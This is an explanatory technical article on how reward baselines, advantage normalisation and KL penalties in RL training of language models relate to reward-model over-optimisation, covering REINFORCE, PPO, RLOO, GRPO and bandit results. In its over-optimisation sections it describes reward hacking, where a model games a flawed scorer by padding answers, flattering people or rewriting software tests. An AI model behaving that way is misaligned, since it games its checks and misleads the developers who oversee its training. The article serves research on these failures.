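# How reward baselines and normalisation shape over-optimisation in reinforcement learning

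## Baselines, advantages, normalisation and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Developers of language models use it late in training. The model writes responses to a prompt, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The scorer may be a set of software tests, another language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The reward always stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the response helps the person who asked. The scorer's reward is called the proxy reward, and the thing it stands in for is called the true reward.

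Training algorithms seldom use the raw proxy reward. Most first subtract a reference value, many then divide by a measure of spread, and a few transform the reward nonlinearly around a chosen point. Practitioners adopted these steps mainly to keep training stable, but the steps also affect how strongly a given amount of reward changes the model. This matters because long training against an imperfect proxy can lower the true reward, which is called over-optimisation. If the reference value rises with past rewards, further reward may count for less, depending on which of these steps is used.

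### The policy gradient

The model under training is the policy: a probability distribution over responses. Write π(a|s) for the probability that it answers prompt s with response a, and r(a) for the reward of that response. Training tries to raise the expected reward, Σ π(a|s) r(a), by changing the model's parameters θ. Only π depends on θ, so the slope of the expected reward is Σ r(a) ∇π(a|s), where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each parameter. And since ∇π = π ∇log π, the slope is also

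E[ r(a) ∇log π(a|s) ],

an average over responses that the policy itself produces. This is what makes the method practical. Nobody has to enumerate every possible response; it is enough to sample some, score them and average. The factor ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes response a more probable, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction.

REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, already had one more term:

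Δθ = α (r − b) ∇log π(a|s).

Here α is the learning rate, b is the baseline, and r − b is the advantage. The update makes the sampled response more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. The "O" in REINFORCE comes from "Offset Reinforcement", which refers to the baseline (Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Subtracting b looks as if it should change what the model learns. On average it does not, and the proof takes two lines:

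E[ b ∇log π(a|s) ] = b Σ π(a|s) · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = b Σ ∇π(a|s)

= b ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities sum to one for all parameter values, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument also requires moving b outside the sum, which is valid only if b is the same for every response the policy might have drawn. It may depend on the prompt or on the whole history of training. Similarly, for tasks with many steps, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the baseline can be any function of the states and actions before the current action.

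The baseline changes how noisy the updates are. Suppose every reward for a prompt lies between 1.0 and 1.3. Without a baseline, every sampled response is pushed up, even the worst, and the better responses gain probability over the others only because their pushes are slightly larger on average. With a baseline of 1.15, responses that score below 1.15 are pushed down and those that score above it are pushed up. The expected update is the same in both cases, but individual updates vary much less with the baseline. This equality is only guaranteed for a single update from a fixed policy, so a long run of noisy updates could still end up somewhere different with a baseline than without one.

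### Setting the baseline

The baseline that needs the least computation is a running average of all rewards so far. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write it as b = (1/S) Σ R(xˢ, yˢ), where S is the number of training steps and (xˢ, yˢ) is the prompt and response at step s. This average rises as the policy improves. Because it is the same for all prompts, every response to a hard prompt may score below it, and every response to an easy prompt may score above it.

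A critic gives a finer estimate. This is a second network that predicts the expected reward still to come, V(s), from the text so far. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on training language models from human feedback, uses a critic and computes the advantage of each token (a word or piece of a word) by generalised advantage estimation. One first takes the critic's surprise at each step,

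δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and then adds up the surprises from that token onward with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is usually 1 for language models. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the update relies on the critic. At λ = 1, the sum reduces to the actual remaining reward minus V(sₜ). The critic is then a pure baseline, and its errors add noise but no bias. Below 1, the critic's predictions partly replace rewards the model received, so its errors bias the update. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than noise because extra samples can't remove it, but they accepted some bias in robot control because the noise there was so large. Language models seem to be different. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ in PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as λ fell. They attribute this to the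 pretrained model already concentrating its probability on a few plausible tokens, which leaves too little noise to justify adding bias to reduce it.

PPO has another distinctive part, the clip. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the sample. PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ),

so once a token with positive advantage has become more than 1+ε times as probable, it gets no further push from that batch. The clip limits the step per batch. It does not reduce the reward.

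Two newer methods dispense with the critic and sample several responses to the same prompt, a group of size G. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline for each one:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G−1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of its baseline, so the two-line proof applies exactly. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), which applies RLOO to chains of reasoning, notes that the software treats rewards and baselines as constants when it computes the gradient, so the gradient does not push the model to lower its own baseline.

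Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and which became popular for training on reasoning problems, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁…r_G)) / std(r₁…r_G).

GRPO keeps PPO's clip and gives every token in a response the same advantage. The group mean includes the sampled response's own reward, which breaks the condition that the baseline b must not depend on that response, but the effect is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the RLOO advantage equals the centred reward times G/(G−1), where G is the group size. Before any division by the standard deviation, the two methods therefore push in the same direction, and using the group mean only makes the step smaller, at three quarters of the RLOO step in a group of four.

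### Dividing by the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect. If four responses to one prompt have proxy rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the group mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.112.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Minus the group mean | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Minus the mean of the other three (RLOO) | −0.20 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
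| Centred and divided by the group's standard deviation (GRPO) | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

If the rewards are instead 10, 11, 12 and 13, the centred values become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, ten times as large as before. The standard deviation is also ten times as large, so the last row does not change. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore keeps the order and relative spacing of the four rewards but discards the size of the differences between them.

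The result changes if the standard deviation is computed over more than one group. Suppose a batch contains both groups, and the algorithm centres each on its own mean but divides all eight values by their common standard deviation, about 0.79. The top response then gets an advantage of 0.19 in the first group and 1.89 in the second, so the ten-to-one ratio between the prompts remains. A running standard deviation, computed over the history of training, also preserves the ratio and acts like a learning rate that changes slowly with the spread of past rewards. This change may have little effect in practice, because most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that already rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a factor common to all advantages mostly cancels out. A factor that differs from prompt to prompt does not cancel, and in effect changes the objective by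 giving each prompt its own weight.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation also caps the advantage at √(G−1) for a group of G responses, which is about 1.73 for four responses and 7.9 for 64. If the fourth response in a group of four exploits a flaw in the scorer and its reward rises from 1.3 to 13 while the other rewards stay the same, its centred advantage rises from 0.15 to 8.93, but its normalised advantage rises only from 1.34 to 1.73. Further reward therefore counts for less, but the outlier also increases the divisor for the whole group. The other three responses now have normalised advantages of −0.60, −0.58 and −0.56, so the differences among them nearly disappear from the update.

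### Why a reward model has no natural zero

Whether anything of value is lost with the level and the size of a reward depends on what those numbers meant in the first place. For a reward model the level means nothing. Developers usually fit such models with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ).

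Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. The predicted preferences also stay the same, so the comparisons cannot favour the original reward model over the shifted one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in terms of identifiability: pairwise data identify only differences in reward. The shift can also differ between prompts, so a score of 2 on a question about cooking and a score of 2 on a question about tax law need not indicate equal quality. Centring scores within each prompt therefore loses nothing that the comparisons established, whereas using a running average over all prompts mixes their unrelated zero points and adds noise.

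The size of a reward difference does carry information. A gap of 0.3 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 57 per cent, and a gap of 3 to about 95 per cent. The two groups above have these gaps between their best and worst responses, but per-group division makes the groups indistinguishable. The raw gaps are not fully reliable either, because a reward model can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated.

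### Over-optimisation

A proxy that ranks ordinary responses well can still fail on the responses that training eventually finds. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples but stops improving on new ones. In over-optimisation, the training score is the wrong target, and pursuing it improves the policy at first and later makes it worse. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The closely related term "reward hacking" refers to behaviour that earns proxy reward through a flaw in the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,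 2026) gives padded answers, flattery and rewritten software tests as examples.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for measurements in this field. The study needed far more preference labels than the researchers could buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used the labels to fit smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained GPT-3-type policies against the proxies with PPO. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

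They plotted both scores against the policy's drift from its starting point. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical distance between two probability distributions, and with d = √KL the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d).

The formula is an empirical fit with constants α and β. It puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that value. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so their peak was later and higher. The formula cannot be right very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

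Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, with X and Z both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so each extra unit of proxy reward brings only Var(X)/(Var(X)+Var(Z)) units of true reward, or one half when the variances are equal. Because this ratio is constant, the true reward keeps rising, so this model can't explain the observed fall in the gold score. They suspect the main cause is that the policy moves into regions where the proxy had no training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length well after length has stopped helping.

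In these runs, PPO's critic kept re-estimating the expected reward as the policy improved, but the gold score still began to fall. An adaptive baseline that follows past reward is evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The experiment did not vary the baseline, so it does not show whether the critic sped up the fall or delayed it.

Later work has mostly supported the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how much a policy can improve with a given amount of preference data. In this model, the achievable gain in true reward grows as √min(log M,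 K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more divergence than roughly log M adds no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, √log M fitted the dependence on M well, though in several settings log M fitted almost equally well. The policies in these tests came from selecting or reweighting sampled responses, so the result has not yet been tested with reinforcement learning.

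### Baseline, reference reward, reference policy

The baseline b appears in the update but not in the objective. Its expected effect on the update is zero, so it can change from step to step without changing what the policy is meant to maximise.

A reference reward is the proxy score of a comparison response to the same prompt. Training includes it in the reward by replacing r with f(r − r_ref). If f is linear with slope one, subtracting r_ref shifts all scores for the prompt equally and has no more effect than a baseline would. If f is curved, as in rewards that saturate above the reference, r_ref determines which responses fall on the steep part of the curve and which fall on the flat part, which changes the objective.

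A reference policy involves no reward at all. It is a frozen copy of the model, normally the one from which training began, and a KL penalty discourages drift away from it. In the form that Ahmadian and colleagues give, training maximises

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where β now sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β of the over-optimisation curve. RLOO implementations normally fold the penalty into the reward in this way. GRPO adds it separately, after the rewards have gone through the division, so that the 1.0–1.3 group and the 10–13 group pull equally hard against the same penalty. How much the penalty protects is in dispute. Lambert holds that a stronger one reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it only stopped the drift earlier, and that the gold score at any given distance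 was no better for it, with the warning that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

"Diminishing marginal reward" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that each further unit of raw reward adds less to the objective, as happens when f flattens out, or that each further unit changes the policy less even though it still adds a full unit to the objective. Subtracting a baseline b fixed before the draw has neither effect, because one more unit of reward still adds one unit to the advantage, however high b is. Dividing the advantage by a standard deviation s changes that increase to 1/s. Doubling the spread of rewards therefore halves the update from the same gap between two responses, at least before the optimiser rescales the step. If s is the same for all prompts, the optimal policy does not change, though training may take longer to reach it.

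## Bandit problems where the choice of baseline decides what is learned

In a bandit problem, the policy picks one of a few actions, called arms, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Bandits involve no long texts, critics or reward models, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the baseline. If a baseline only made the updates less noisy, two baselines that leave the same amount of noise should lead to the same learning.

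### Equal noise, different outcomes

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this on a bandit with three arms that always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy has one parameter θᵢ per arm and picks arm i with probability πᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σ e^θⱼ, a formula known as the softmax. They trained it with natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that measures a step by how far it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters. For a bandit this comes down to a simple rule. Draw an arm i, and change only that arm's parameter:

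θᵢ ← θᵢ + α (rᵢ − b)/πᵢ.

Dividing by πᵢ makes up for rare draws, so each parameter moves by α(rᵢ − b) per step on average. The baseline lowers all three parameters by the same average amount, and a shift common to all of them does not change the probabilities.

The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline b, with its minimum at a value b* that depends on the current policy, so b* + ½ and b* − ½ give updates with equal variance. Chung and colleagues compared these two baselines from a bad starting policy, with about 88 per cent of the probability on the worst arm and 0.6 per cent on the best. With the higher baseline, the policy ended on the best arm in all fifteen runs. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly concentrated on a single arm, and some settled on the one that pays 0.7. The same happened in some runs with b* itself, even though it minimises the variance.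 The researchers call this fast narrowing committal behaviour, and use non-committal for policies that stay spread out for longer.

### How a low baseline locks in an early draw

Suppose a bandit has two arms that pay 1 and 0, and the baseline is fixed at −1. The better arm has an advantage of 2 and the worse arm an advantage of 1. Both are positive, so whichever arm the policy draws becomes more probable. The better arm gains on average, but a single run can still settle on the worse one. Each draw of the worse arm moves the parameter by at least α in that arm's favour, so if the first few draws all land on it, the probability of the better arm shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. The probability of drawing the worse arm at every step is the product of its probabilities at each step. These approach 1 fast enough that the infinite product stays above zero, so there is a positive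 chance that the policy never draws the better arm.

Chung and colleagues ran this case 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps a run. The policy ended on the worse arm in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem, because drawing the worse arm then lowers its probability.

The variance-minimising baseline, b*, falls in this safe range with two arms, but not necessarily with three. The proof uses the same rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starts from equal probabilities. b* is a weighted average of the rewards, in which each arm's weight is its probability times the squared length of ∇log πᵢ. At the start the weights are equal and b* is about 0.57, which is below the second arm's reward of 0.7, so drawing that arm makes it more probable. As the second arm becomes nearly certain, its ∇log π shrinks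 towards zero and its reward drops out of the average, so b* falls towards 0.5, the mean of the other two rewards.

The table shows a run in which the policy has drawn only the second arm so far. It includes the value baseline, the policy's current expected reward Σ πᵢrᵢ, for comparison.

| Probability of the 0.7 arm | 33% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-minimising baseline | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
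| Advantage of the 0.7 arm with that baseline | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Value baseline | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.698 |
| Advantage of the 0.7 arm with that baseline | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

With the variance-minimising baseline, the advantage of the second arm grows as the policy becomes more likely to choose it. The argument from the two-armed case then applies, so the policy has a positive probability of choosing the second arm forever, at any step size. This proves only that failure is possible, and smaller steps made it rarer in the experiments.

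Any baseline between 0.7 and 1, which Chung and colleagues call a gap baseline, avoids this problem. At 0.85, for example, the three advantages are 0.15, −0.15 and −0.85, so every draw shifts probability towards the best arm, even when another arm is drawn. Chung and colleagues prove that the policy then converges to the best arm with probability 1, although its updates are noisier than with b*. They conclude that the sign of the advantage matters more than the variance. The method is of limited practical use because choosing a gap baseline requires knowing roughly the rewards of the two best arms.

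### How far the result extends

The plain policy gradient, which REINFORCE and GRPO use, is less prone to permanent failure because its steps shrink as the policy nears certainty, even when it is nearing the wrong arm. For two arms, Chung and colleagues prove that it reaches the better arm with any bounded baseline, provided the step sizes decrease on a standard schedule. In their experiments, however, runs with a low baseline could stay near the wrong arm until they ended. For bandits with fixed rewards, *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports that training reaches the best arm with or without a value baseline. With the baseline, every draw after some point makes the best arm more probable. If at least one other arm has a positive reward, training without the baseline never stops producing draws that make the best arm less probable.

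The learning rate can also make the policy commit to an arm at random. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a case where two arms are nearly tied for best and all the others are much worse. Unless the learning rate is very small, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one of the two good arms, more or less by chance, as it moves away from the bad ones.

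Chung and colleagues also tested a multi-step task, a grid of four rooms with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 in the nearer rooms and 1 in the farthest. With natural policy gradient, low baselines narrowed the policy sooner and lowered its return, and with the lowest baseline the policy ended up reaching no goal. With the plain gradient, the difference was small. When the researchers scaled the baseline shifts to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline kept the policy more spread out but lowered its return. A higher baseline therefore protects exploration fairly reliably but does not always improve the return.

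### The committal rate

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) uses the committal rate to measure how quickly a policy commits to an arm. Suppose the policy draws the same arm at every step, and let π_t be that arm's probability after t steps. The committal rate is roughly the largest exponent k for which 1 − π_t, the probability left for all the other arms, shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ. For natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, 1 − π_t shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite. With the value baseline, the rate is exactly 1.

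A rate of 1 is the boundary between getting stuck and getting out. If the remainder at step t is 1/t², the chance of never drawing another arm from step 2 onward is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

If the remainder is 1/t, the same product up to step T is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … = 1/T, which goes to zero as T grows. The policy is then certain to draw another arm eventually, even after an unlucky start.

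The last row of the table shows why the value baseline falls on this boundary. When one arm dominates, the policy's expected reward is close to that arm's reward, and the arm's advantage is at most about as large as the probability left for the other arms. Each further draw of the arm therefore moves the policy less, and the arm's parameter grows only like log t. Once a better arm is drawn and gains probability, the expected reward can rise above the dominant arm's reward, making the dominant arm's advantage negative. In the three-armed example, this happens when the best arm is more than 7/3 times as probable as the worst.

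Mei and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with the value baseline converges to the best arm with probability 1 when rewards are bounded, even if they are noisy. The expected shortfall from the best reward after t steps is O(1/t). The theorem assumes that the baseline is the true expected reward, and for noisy rewards it also needs a step size set from the true advantage. A real training run has only estimates of both. The constant in front of 1/t can also be enormous, because it grows as the best arm's lowest probability during training falls. In one simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88 per cent of its probability on an arm worth 0.95, while the best arm was worth 0.97. Its expected reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million steps before improving.

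The method always reaches the best arm with the value baseline but sometimes fails without a baseline. Mei and colleagues attribute this difference to the baseline making the updates less aggressive, in the sense of a lower committal rate. Lower variance cannot explain it, because the noise is unbounded in both cases. Without a baseline, the average squared size of the update is the sum of r(a)²/π(a) over the arms. With the value baseline, the terms become (r(a) − V)²/π(a), where V is the expected reward. Both sums grow without limit as the policy approaches certainty on one arm, because the probabilities of the others go to zero.

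### When the best-paying arm is an exploit

In these studies the reward is also the goal, so a run fails only if it settles on an arm with less reward than the best one. When the reward is an imperfect proxy, the effect of committing to one arm depends on which arm is flawed. Suppose the three arms are ways of answering a question, the rewards are proxy scores, and the 0.7 arm is padding the answer. A low baseline could make the policy settle on padding after a few chance draws, before it has tried the better answer enough to learn that it scores higher. A baseline could plausibly make reward hacking worse in this way.

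Now suppose that the arm with a score of 1 exploits a flaw in the scorer, and the 0.7 arm is an honest answer. The value baseline leads to the exploit with probability 1. A committal baseline would sometimes settle on the honest answer and so do better on the true reward. The experiment of Gao and colleagues looks more like this second case, since the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Avoiding premature commitment helps training find the answer with the highest proxy reward, which is an advantage only if that answer is also the best on the true reward.

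### Training on data from an older policy

In all of this the policy learned from its own draws. Training of language models often departs from that, because generating and scoring responses is slow and the model may have changed by the time an update uses them. Developers also reuse old responses to save computation. If the samples come from an older policy μ, the average contribution of the baseline is

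b Σ μ(a) ∇log π(a),

which is no longer zero once π differs from μ. It points in the direction of imitation, since it makes whatever μ produced more probable. The baseline enters the update with a minus sign, so lowering it adds imitation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets a lowered baseline in just this way, as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that copies an older policy's responses.

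Weighting each sample by π/μ, a correction called importance sampling, restores the original expectation. For a long text, however, the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, left the correction out and studied what the baseline V does without it. For a softmax policy, the average change in the parameter of arm y is proportional to

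μ(y)(r(y) − V) − (V_μ − V) π(y),

where V_μ is the mean reward of the old policy. The first term does not depend on the current policy. If V is below the mean, the second term holds back each arm in proportion to the probability it already has, and training settles on a stable mixture. If V equals the mean, the second term vanishes. The first then pushes in the same direction at every step, until the arm with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V) has all the probability. That arm need not be the best one, because the old policy's habits count as well as the rewards.

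We can apply their formula for the end point to the arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Suppose the old policy drew these arms 10, 70 and 20 per cent of the time, for a mean reward of 0.59.

| Baseline V | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.59 (the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final probability of the arm paying 1 | 12.6% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Final probability of the arm paying 0.7 | 74.8% | 83.1% | 89.5% | 100% |
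| Final probability of the arm paying 0 | 12.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected reward | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

All four policies improve on the old one, but if the new policy supplies the data for the next round, the policy in the last column can never recover the best arm. Arnal and colleagues prove that a baseline below the mean never lowers the expected reward from one round to the next. Reaching the best arm over many rounds requires a baseline below a further threshold, though a very low baseline slows progress. With a baseline above the mean, the outcome depends on where training started, and the new policy can be worse than the old one.

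Training on old data reverses the effect of a low baseline that Chung and colleagues found. When a policy learns from its own samples, a low baseline narrows it, because actions that training reinforces appear more often in later samples. In a fixed set of old samples, reinforcing an action doesn't change how often it appears. Reinforcing every sample pulls the policy back towards the mixture that produced them, so a low baseline keeps the policy broad.

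Arnal and colleagues saw the same sharp change in a bandit with 100 arms and a mean reward of about 0.54. The final policy still used many arms when the baseline was just below the mean, but only one when the baseline equalled the mean. They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using old data from a copy of the model that they refreshed every 250 steps. The baseline was the mean reward of a group of eight answers plus a shift δ. Accuracy tended to improve as δ rose towards zero from below, but it collapsed once δ reached zero, where the baseline is the plain group mean. All seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with δ = 0 collapsed. Training was more stable at δ = −0.1, the value they suggest.

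An outside comparison gives less clear-cut results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that a version of the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. That version scored higher than GRPO on four benchmarks and lower on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that with a KL penalty, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response at the best policy. If the baseline is the group mean of these penalised rewards, every advantage is then zero, whichever policy generated the response, and old data no longer push the model away from the optimum. In their account, lowering the baseline further acts as pessimism, which keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data cover well.

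A baseline that is too low can reinforce wrong answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calculates advantages for rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the answers is right and the baseline is p + δ, a right answer has an advantage of 1 − p − δ and a wrong one has −(p + δ). At δ = −0.1, on a prompt where only one answer in twenty is right, a wrong answer has an advantage of +0.05, so training reinforces it.

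## Does a moving baseline make a repeated reward wear off?

If the policy keeps giving the same high-reward answer, the critic's prediction rises towards that answer's reward and the advantage shrinks towards zero. Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023) argued in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that the reward still never stops affecting the policy. Mode collapse is when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs. Turner and Einhorn proposed a different baseline so that each kind of rewarded event would change the policy by only a limited amount.

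Their example is a text that begins "We had a". The policy continues with "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5.

### The average push between two actions

Each action has a softmax parameter, its logit. Write g for the logit of "wedding" minus that of "party", and p for the probability of "wedding", so that p = 1/(1+e⁻ᵍ). In the plain policy gradient, a draw with advantage A raises the logit of the drawn action by αA times the probability of the other action, and lowers the other logit by the same amount. Drawing "wedding" therefore changes g by 2α(1−p)(1−b), and drawing "party" changes it by −2αp(0.5−b). Weighting each change by how often it happens gives the average:

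p · 2α(1−p)(1−b) − (1−p) · 2αp(0.5−b) = 2αp(1−p)(1−0.5).

The baseline b cancels out, leaving 2p(1−p) times the reward difference times the learning rate. The table uses a learning rate of 1 and counts updates by treating training as a smooth average.

| Probability of "wedding" | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Average change in the gap per update | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
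| Updates needed from an even start | 0 | 13 | 108 | 1,013 |

The average push fades because it contains the factor p(1−p), which shrinks as the policy saturates. An adapting baseline changes how much each draw contributes to the push, but not the average. At p = 0.9 without a baseline, each "wedding" widens the gap by 0.2 and each "party" narrows it by 0.9, for an average widening of 0.09. With the expected reward of 0.95 as the baseline, each "wedding" widens the gap by only 0.01, so the reward seems to have worn off. But each occasional "party" now widens the gap by 0.81, which keeps the average at 0.09.

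The gap also grows without limit, roughly like log t for large t, and the probability of "party" falls roughly like 1/t. This agrees with *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which proves that the shortfall from the best reward shrinks at a rate of O(1/t) when training uses exact gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to sampled updates with noisy rewards and a constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. It shows that no action's probability falls faster than about 1/t, so the policy keeps drawing every action, and that the noise in the updates shrinks on its own as the policy nears certainty.

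### The critic that swings back and forth

Turner and Einhorn explain the unlimited growth differently. They set the critic's learning rate to 1, so its estimate always equals the last reward received. They also simplify the policy update by adding the full advantage to the logit of the drawn action, without the factor for the other action's probability. If the critic starts at zero and the draws are "wedding", "party", "party", "wedding", the advantages are 1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the probability of "wedding" goes from 50 per cent to 73, 82, 82 and 88. A "party" after a "wedding" lowers the critic's estimate, so the next "wedding" has a positive advantage again, and the cycle can repeat forever.

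The arithmetic is right, but the swings don't make the gap grow. After the first draw, the gap in their example widens by 0.5 whenever the policy switches from one word to the other and stays the same when it repeats a word. Switches occur on a fraction 2p(1−p) of the draws, so the gap widens by an average of 2p(1−p) × 0.5 per draw, as before. A steady critic that always predicted the expected reward would give the same average.

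### Subtracting the value of the action taken

Turner and Einhorn's proposal is to replace the value of the situation, v(s), by the value of the action the policy took, q(s,a):

A*(s,a) = r + γv(s′) − q(s,a).

They call this the action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE). TD stands for temporal difference, and a TD error is a critic's prediction error. In the two-word example there is no later step, so A* is the reward minus the critic's current estimate for that word. Because this baseline depends on the action, it can change the average update, which is its purpose here. Once the critic predicts both rewards correctly, both advantages are zero and learning stops, even though "wedding" still earns a higher reward.

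The total amount of reinforcement follows from the critic's own update. Suppose the critic moves by a fraction η of its error after each draw:

q ← q + η(r − q).

The error r − q is also the advantage, so each advantage equals the resulting change in q divided by η. When we sum all the advantages an action has received, the intermediate values of q cancel, leaving (q_now − q_start)/η. With a constant reward and a critic that starts at zero, this sum approaches r/η and never exceeds it. Noise in the rewards doesn't remove the limit, because the sum still depends only on the starting and current values of q.

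For a policy learning rate of α, each logit therefore ends at its starting value plus αr/η. In the post's other example, pizza earns 10 and cookies earn 11. With α and η both equal to 1 and equal starting logits, the cookie logit ends 1 higher, so the policy chooses cookies 73 per cent of the time and pizza 27 per cent. PPO would push cookies towards 100 per cent. The 73 per cent figure depends heavily on the critic's learning rate, though.

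| Critic's learning rate η | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reinforcement of pizza | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Total reinforcement of cookies | 11 | 22 | 110 |
| Final probability of cookies | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |

A slow critic takes longer to catch up, so the policy is reinforced for longer. At η = 0.1 the total reinforcement is still finite, but the policy has effectively collapsed.

The end point also relies on the simplified policy update. Under the true softmax gradient, the effect of an advantage depends on the probabilities at the time of the draw, so the order of the draws matters. For "wedding" and "party" with η = 1, the simplified rule gives "wedding" a final probability of 62 per cent in either order. The true gradient gives it 57 per cent if "wedding" is drawn first and 68 per cent if "party" is.

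Turner hoped that limited reinforcement would reduce the damage from a badly specified reward. If one sentence about a barn scores highly, the critic soon learns to predict its score, and the sentence receives no further reinforcement. He concedes that if the scorer gives high scores to barn sentences in general, it could keep reinforcing new ones whose scores the critic has not yet learned to predict.

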